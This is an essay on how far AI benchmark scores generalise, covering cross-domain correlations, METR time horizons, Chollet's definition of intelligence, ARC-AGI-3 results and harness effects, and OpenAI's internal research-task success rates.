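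The correlations can be useful even if they have a shared cause. As long as developers improve their models by making them larger and training them on more data of every kind, a higher security score will usually accompany higher scores on other tasks. The inference fails when a developer trains a model specifically for one kind of task. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds.

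### Whether security scores rise with the others

Scores on security tasks have risen steeply along with most other scores, but this alone is weak evidence of a link, because any two rising trends correlate. Comparisons between models released at about the same time are more informative.

*DefenderBench* (2025), a set of security tasks that includes simulated network intrusions, compared three sizes of one model. GPT-4.1 scored 63.9, the "mini" version 58.9 and the "nano" version 47.5. This supports a link between security and general ability, but we would also expect it if the shared-cause objection is right. Reasoning versions of models did no better than the standard versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 81.7 without extended reasoning and 78.4 with it. Extended reasoning had greatly improved results in competition mathematics and on hard science questions, but that improvement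 didn't carry over to these security tasks.

Among weak models, scores on one kind of task may be unrelated to scores on another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general capability with the risk they showed on Cybench. Models with a general capability score below 0.4 showed almost no measurable risk, and above that level, risk tended to rise with general capability.

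Developers' accounts of training provide a better test, because they can show whether a model became good at security without being trained for it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in programming, reasoning and acting autonomously. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a separate index and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

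If Anthropic's account is accurate, general training can produce strong security skills as a by-product. But outsiders can't check the training data, and programming is closely related to writing exploits. The case is good evidence that security skills improve along with programming and autonomy, but not along with less related skills such as medical judgement.

Specialising in code doesn't always give a model higher scores on security tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a code-specialised model did about as well as other open models, or worse. The report also says that safety training may have affected the model's behaviour in the tests, so its scores may understate its ability.

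Training can also work in the other direction and raise only security scores. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained specifically for security. It scored 75.3% on a test of matching reported flaws to their root causes, and its security results were competitive with those of much larger models. The developers didn't expect the model to improve at other things, but they ran ten general benchmarks to check that specialisation had not made it worse at them.

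The same security score can therefore support different conclusions about a model's other abilities. Suppose a model is at level 3 in security, programming and law. General training might raise all three to 5, while training on security alone might raise security to 5 and leave the others at 3. An evaluator who sees only the security level can't tell whether to expect better results in law without knowing how the developer trained the model.

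### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use two checks to decide whether a test measures a particular ability. Its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, models' scores on a security test should correlate strongly with their scores on other security tests and less strongly with their scores on a history exam. If both correlations were equally strong, the security test would be measuring a model's overall ability and not its security skill.

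Benchmarks usually do better on the convergent check. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming. The median between benchmarks in different categories was only slightly lower, at 0.68. This is encouraging for claim 3, since a ranking in one category is a fair guide to the ranking in another. But it also means that labelling a benchmark "reasoning" or "coding" does little to distinguish it from the others.

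The spread in release dates inflates both figures. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A stricter check would compare only models released within a few months of each other. Some of the correlations also come from as few as five models.

Some measures correlate only weakly with the rest. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools while working on a task. The correlation between models' safety scores and their general ratings from users was only about 0.10, so a higher capability score is no reason to expect safer behaviour. The result doesn't show that one ability is a poor predictor of another, because safety in this sense is a tendency rather than an ability.

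Benchmark developers seldom make the comparisons these checks require. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues selected from 46,114 conference papers, only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others that measure something similar. Just over half of the articles offered evidence of validity, but that evidence included arguments that the tasks were realistic, which don't show whether the scores agree with anything else. Pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

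The review also identified features that can make benchmarks correlate for reasons other than general ability. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6% took at least some of their questions from existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks that share questions will correlate even if they have different labels. The review also found that 21.1% required answers in a specific format, which some models find difficult. A model that often breaks the format would lose marks in mathematics, law and security, and the evaluator might mistake this one weakness for low general ability.

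Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately. For a security suite, an evaluator could first check that every model can use the command line and submit a flag in the right form. Any remaining correlation between the security scores and the other scores would then be better evidence of shared ability.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Correlations show whether models rank similarly on different kinds of task, but not whether a model can handle equally difficult tasks of each kind. A system could lead in both programming and operating a computer by sight, yet manage two-hour tasks in one and only two-minute tasks in the other. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

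METR fitted its usual curve to benchmarks with results for separate tasks or levels of difficulty. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own suite, these estimates were usually within 25% of those from the standard method. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if human time predicted difficulty too weakly. The cutoff was a slope below 0.25 for more than half the models, which means that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28.

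| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None given |

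Horizons for computer use grew at a similar rate to those for software but lagged by about two years. This lag is consistent with computer-use horizons being 40 to 100 times shorter, because a gap of that size is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months. An evaluator who knew only the software result would have predicted the direction of change in computer use fairly well but greatly overestimated how long a task the systems could complete.

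A single missing skill may explain much of the gap. On one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its makers examined. More accurate clicking could therefore have raised the score sharply without much change in any other ability. The self-driving result is less relevant to claim 3 because it comes from Tesla's driving software rather than the language models in the other rows.

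The video test shows that the method doesn't suit every kind of task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), but that doesn't mean the model could do that much work.

To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of video length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, since the question stays the same length. People can also skip through a video, so its length isn't a good measure of how long they work on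 the question.

All the systems in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmarks cover a small part of human work. METR notes that they leave out most of the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also thinks benchmark makers may favour areas where they expect progress soon. The similar growth rates are therefore good evidence about tasks that a computer can easily present and score, but weak evidence about other tasks. In its more recent guidance, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

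### Links that don't form a chain

An evaluator without direct evidence that security scores predict, say, office work might try to connect them through programming. One study might show that security scores correlate with programming scores at 0.7, and another that programming scores correlate with office work at 0.7. It is tempting to conclude that security must predict office work too. But for three quantities with these two correlations, the lowest possible value of the third is:

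0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

So security and office work could be unrelated. Programming might share one set of skills with security and a different set with office work.

Reynolds (2026) argues more generally, in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that two well-supported inferences may not support the conclusion drawn by joining them. The conclusion of the first must match the premise of the second in system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. A shared word can hide a mismatch. For example, one study of "legal reasoning" may test a bare model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another tests a search tool whose memos a lawyer then checks. Because these differ in system and conditions, the first result cannot serve as a premise for the second.

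Reynolds gives a real example from the same field. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Retrieving documents was a reason to expect fewer errors, but measuring how many remained required testing the finished tools.

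A similar chain of inference, from eight flags out of ten to skill at security challenges and then to skill at many other things, may not hold for the successor system. The last step relies on published studies showing that scores on many benchmarks correlate. But the flags came from an agent with tools and a large token budget, whereas many of the published scores came from models that answered short questions. Most of those models were also older and weaker, and the correlation could be lower among today's leading systems. An evaluator can address both problems by running the same sample of recent systems on both kinds of task under similar conditions, though testing the new system directly on the other tasks may be simpler.

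### Capability without generality

A pair of measures from 2021 separates how capable a system is from how evenly its capability covers different tasks. Both use the system's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is high if the system solves nearly everything up to a certain level and nearly nothing beyond it, and low if its successes are scattered over a wide range of difficulty:

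spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose a suite has equal numbers of security and law tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its solved tasks is 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. System B solves every security task and no law task. It solves half the tasks at each level, so its capability is also 5, but the average difficulty of its solved tasks is 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

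Capability and generality can vary separately in practice as well as in theory. Test results from people, other animals and AI systems include very specialised individuals with high capability and general ones with low capability. An assistant that could do every simple task but no hard ones would be fully general in this sense, though few people would call it intelligent.

If the evaluator had used only the security tasks, System B would have had a capability of 10 and infinite generality. It would have looked twice as capable as System A and just as general. A suite that covers only one field can show whether a system is consistent within that field, but not whether the system specialises in it.

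This measure of generality also has little meaning unless a law task at level 5 is as demanding as a security task at level 5, and methods for grading difficulty can disagree even about tasks within security. Unlike a general factor, however, this kind of generality is a property of one system, so it doesn't change when the evaluator adds other models to the comparison.

### Ability profiles

An evaluator can report a profile with a separate estimate for each ability instead of a single overall number. The General Scales described earlier do this by matching a system's abilities with the demands of each task. Krumdick and colleagues found that several abilities together predicted new scores better than one did, which suggests that the extra detail is useful.

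A profile of separate abilities needs more data than a single score. If an evaluator divides 100 equally informative tasks evenly among ten abilities and estimates each ability only from its own tasks, each estimate's standard error will be about 3.2 times that of a single estimate based on all 100. Krumdick and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping estimates close to a single general ability when a model has answered few questions, and giving more weight to the narrower abilities as evidence accumulates. A profile also needs discriminant validity, meaning that its scores measure different abilities, because ten scores that always rise and fall together contain little more information than one.

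A profile for an invented system might look like this, with levels from 0 to 10:

| Ability | Tasks attempted | Estimated level | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 40 | 6.0 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Programming | 40 | 6.5 | 5.9 to 7.1 |
| Operating a computer by sight | 20 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| Legal analysis | 0 | Not tested | – |

The system would probably fail at a level-4 task such as filling in forms on a screen, because the profile puts its level for operating a computer by sight at only 2.5. The average of the three tested levels, 5.0, would suggest that it could handle the task. For legal analysis, the evaluator could predict a level using correlations from other models, but should label it as a prediction and give it a much wider range than the tested levels.

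## Separating trained skill from the ability to learn new tasks

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do when tested, but not how much training it needed to get there. That matters for claim 4 if general intelligence means learning new tasks efficiently. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a fixed task can't establish intelligence in this sense, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

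Developers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each. During play, it copies the response from the stored situation most similar to the current one. With enough stored situations, it can master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it never gets better at handling anything really new.

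Chess is the classic example of a skill that a machine can have without being able to learn new tasks. In the 1970s many people thought that playing it well required the full range of rational thought, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves with rules its programmers had written. Neither the program nor the method was much use outside similar board games. Kasparov's skill is good evidence of intelligence because he had to learn chess with abilities that also work on other problems. We can't assume that a machine has such abilities if it acquired its skill in another way.

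Programs that learn from data can have the same weakness. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

### Priors, experience and difficulty

In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence in Chollet's definition:

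skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures the last three quantities against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts training on the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives during training and doesn't already have. If a slow learner needs 100 lessons to absorb what a fast one absorbs in ten, all 100 count for the slow learner and only ten for the fast one.
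- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program that is still missing when one has both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

As a small example of generalisation difficulty, suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true. This rule fails if the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

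Suppose two systems reach a skill level of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The faster learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the slower one scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If programmers give a chess program the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so chess adds nothing to the program's intelligence score, however well it plays.

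The full definition averages these results over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each task. Chollet accepts that the weights are subjective and that other definitions may be valid. Evaluators also can't calculate the result exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program that does a task. They have to approximate it with tasks that require little prior knowledge and allow little practice.

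### Why trained skill may matter as much

A system that is skilled at nearly everything people value might matter as much as one that learns efficiently. If an AI system breaks into a company's network, the harm to the company is the same whether or not the system had practised on thousands of similar networks. Chollet himself says that skill is the right measure when the task is the end goal. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A system could meet such a standard through training alone. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

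Developers can rely on trained skill only if they know which tasks to train for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run his tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Supplying both is expensive, so companies do it first where they expect a profit. How much this limits AI depends on how many valuable tasks are too new or too rare to train for, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

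Broad training may also produce the ability to learn. Large language models that answered without first working through the problem did poorly on Chollet's original puzzles, and making them larger didn't help much. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer, were the first to do much better. The foundation credits such models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with new problems. They acquired it through training, so training evidently gave them more than skill at particular tasks. Chollet allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that learning systems might one day generalise more strongly, but that high skill alone couldn't prove that they had.

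His formula doesn't necessarily penalise a model for having read a large part of the internet. It counts as priors only the information relevant to the task, plus a small amount for finding it among everything else the model knows. If a game is unfamiliar, most of what the model knows is irrelevant and hardly affects the result. A test of learning therefore depends on how unfamiliar its tasks are.

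### What the ARC-AGI tests present

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects. People take about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes.

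The best entry in the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, explains that the new format requires exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the solver could learn from earlier ones.

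Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. The foundation also designed the tests to be easy for humans and hard for AI, so a low AI score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a gap exists but probably exaggerates its size on new tasks in general.

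### How actions become a score

The score for a level compares the number of actions that a person and the AI system took to complete it:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the upper median among people who completed the level, for example the third best of five. It was originally the second best of ten, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch. If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that beats the human figure gets only limited extra credit.

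Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the fifth. A system that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, so a system that finishes every level just within the limit would score about 4%. A very low score can therefore result from slow play as well as from failure to complete levels.

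Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, and neither does anything the model learned in training. The score therefore measures only one part of Chollet's denominator, the experience of the game itself, and not how much relevant knowledge the system already had. The foundation tries to keep that knowledge small by designing games that differ from existing ones and from each other. Its designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

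### Scores from March to September 2026

The main results come from 55 "semi-private" games. The foundation doesn't publish these games, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so there is a small risk of a leak. The scores below for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. All scores are from the foundation's standard test conditions.

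| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to waste many actions while solving games. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from models understanding more of the games, and less from models gradually using fewer moves.

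### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a second score of 99.9% on the same games. The two results differ in what the model could remember:

- With the **standard harness**, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write.
- With the **provider adapter**, the software also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse its earlier work.

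OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, the model had to work out the game again at every move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This score isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games, though some coverage took it to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

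Extra software can also supply strategies that the model would otherwise have to learn. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's strategy worked only on games that suited it, whereas the provider adapter contains no strategy for the games and its results were high across the whole set. Chollet makes the same distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

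Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was turned off, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the older model used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

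The adapter result is the better estimate of how well Astra can learn a game, since the people who took the test didn't forget their reasoning after every move. But Astra didn't solve the games with the standard harness, which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to do.

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's 2019 paper notes that one could also measure intelligence by efficiency in computation, time or energy.

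### What OpenAI and ARC Prize concluded

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presented the 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time and added, "I think it might be about this model."

An earlier draft of the announcement gave the score as 98.6%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the changes in OpenAI's published figures to repeated testing in search of the best result. Both ARC-AGI-3 figures appear in ARC Prize's results, for different reasoning settings. All six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, so choosing the best one made little difference here.

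ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so learning these games efficiently is necessary for AGI but far from sufficient. The result supports a strong claim about Astra's ability to learn small, unfamiliar games, provided the games really were unfamiliar to it.

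### Whether a test of novelty stays novel

A developer who knows only the format of a test like this can prepare a model for it without any leaked answers. A model can generate thousands of similar puzzles and solve them, a program can check the solutions, and the developer can train the next model on the successful reasoning. If the practice puzzles cover the possibilities densely enough, the private test contains little that is new to the model, even though none of the test's questions were in its training data.

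The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

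For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation also keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions. These precautions make it harder to train for particular games, but they can't prevent a developer from training a model to explore, guess rules and recover from mistakes in thousands of similar games.

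Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize credits its score on the benchmark to better reasoning. The Decoder considers targeted training plausible, though unproven, and cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

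Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. The pattern gives that explanation some support, but the difference in overall gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency scores and a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. The game in which the newer model did worse is stronger evidence, though it is only one game.

A broad index can also help show whether a gain is narrow. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. OpenAI may have trained Astra for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or the index may mostly measure knowledge and trained skill, which don't necessarily improve when a model gets better at learning.

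When Artificial Analysis revised its index to include many secret tasks, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. But the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so the scores may have fallen because the models handle ambiguity badly rather than because they had trained on the old tasks. Evaluators could better separate these explanations by making the tasks secret without changing anything else about them.

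The number of actions a system spends exploring is another clue. The foundation estimates how many actions each level takes once a player knows the rules. If that estimate is 20, the human baseline is 50, and a model finishes in 24, the model spent at most four actions finding out how the game works. It may have inferred the rules from the first screen, or it may have been trained on similar games. Evaluators could separate these explanations by changing what a familiar-looking object does. A model that is learning should adjust within a few moves, while one that relies on practice would tend to repeat actions that no longer work.

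The most direct evidence would come from comparing two copies of a model, only one of which gets extra training on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. If that copy gains 40 points on ARC-AGI-3 and 35 points on new tasks in a very different format, the training has improved its ability to learn. If it gains only 2 points on the new tasks, the training has mostly taught it skill at one kind of game. Developers could run this experiment themselves, or give an outside evaluator enough access to their training data to check which kinds of game a model had practised.

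## Comparing scores with open-ended work

Even a system that learns unfamiliar games quickly has shown its ability only on tasks with fixed rules and a goal that a program can check. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. An employee may have to find out what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

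Evaluators choose tasks partly for ease of grading, and developers train AI systems on the same kind of tasks. Reinforcement learning requires many quick, clear judgments of whether the system has succeeded. A program that takes one minute to check a bug fix can check about 10,000 a week, but it may take six months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

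### The realism objection and METR's reply

METR acknowledged this problem when it published its first time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that the best models of March 2025 couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill office work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world impact. Witkin quotes five differences between METR's tasks and real ones:

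- A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require the solver to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the system changes it.

The last two also apply to AISI's Zero Energy range, which had no security team to react to an intruder's mistakes.

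METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because these tasks are more like real work. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do. If the messier tasks also take people longer, their length may explain part of the low success rate. A fairer test would compare messy and tidy tasks of equal length.

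Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a METR author has answered critics of its method and believes the central findings withstand the criticism. In its original defence, METR argued that even if its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, continued growth would in under a decade produce agents that can do a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error shifts the date of any milestone by about two years.

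Witkin replies that this defence works only if all the human times are wrong by the same factor. Experts may be much faster than newcomers on long tasks but save little time on short ones. Suppose newcomers take twice as long as experts on short tasks and eight times as long on long ones. If the horizon, measured in newcomers' time, rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, it doubles six times, or once every four months. In experts' time, it rises from 7.5 minutes to two hours, which is four doublings, or one every six months.

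He also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the horizon intervals widened by only 14%. This result answers the worry about random error well, but it can't rule out a bias that affects long tasks more than short ones.

Even a large bias of that kind would not remove the growth in horizons. By Lee's figures, horizons grew about 360-fold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, from 30 seconds to three hours. If the times for the longest tasks were 18 times too high, the increase would still be 20-fold. Witkin's criticism is therefore a strong objection to treating a horizon as the amount of real work a system can do, but a weaker one to the claim that systems have improved very quickly at tasks like METR's.

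### METR's judgement tasks

METR has since added tasks that a program can't easily score. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 includes two that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers scored them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

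The results of the design task are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR describing newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if they refer to different sets of designs. METR's wording is the better guide to progress, because a count of useful designs would stay at zero while the designs improved from poor to nearly useful.

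Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert scoring is slow, and experts may disagree or change their standards over time. Evaluators could reduce the effect of changing standards by mixing old designs, including some made by people, with the new ones and hiding who or what produced each.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make such judgements more consistent. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements made with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers preferred one to the other.

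Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's result is about 50% to 70%, so the model did worse than people, but the evidence that it did better than chance is weak.

TASTE also measures agreement with people, which isn't the same as being right about research. A model that recognised a good idea most researchers had overlooked would lose marks. To test judgement directly, evaluators would have to carry out some of the proposals and see which produced useful results.

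According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some OpenAI researchers reported a similar weakness at work, saying that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. But researchers working on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on later training and safety monitoring attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are recollections from OpenAI's own staff, so they are only weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

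### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's data come from tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the overall figure rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but data from OpenAI and iXBT show large differences between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
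| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

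In its September report, OpenAI says it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of these tasks and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It did not time people doing them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

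Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make a success rate look more precise than it is. If 32 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46% (32 of 70), but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. Open-ended tasks probably have uncertain outcomes more often, so the remaining sample may lean towards work that is easy to check.

The figures also depend on what counts as success. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes the November figures as covering tasks that agents complete on their own.

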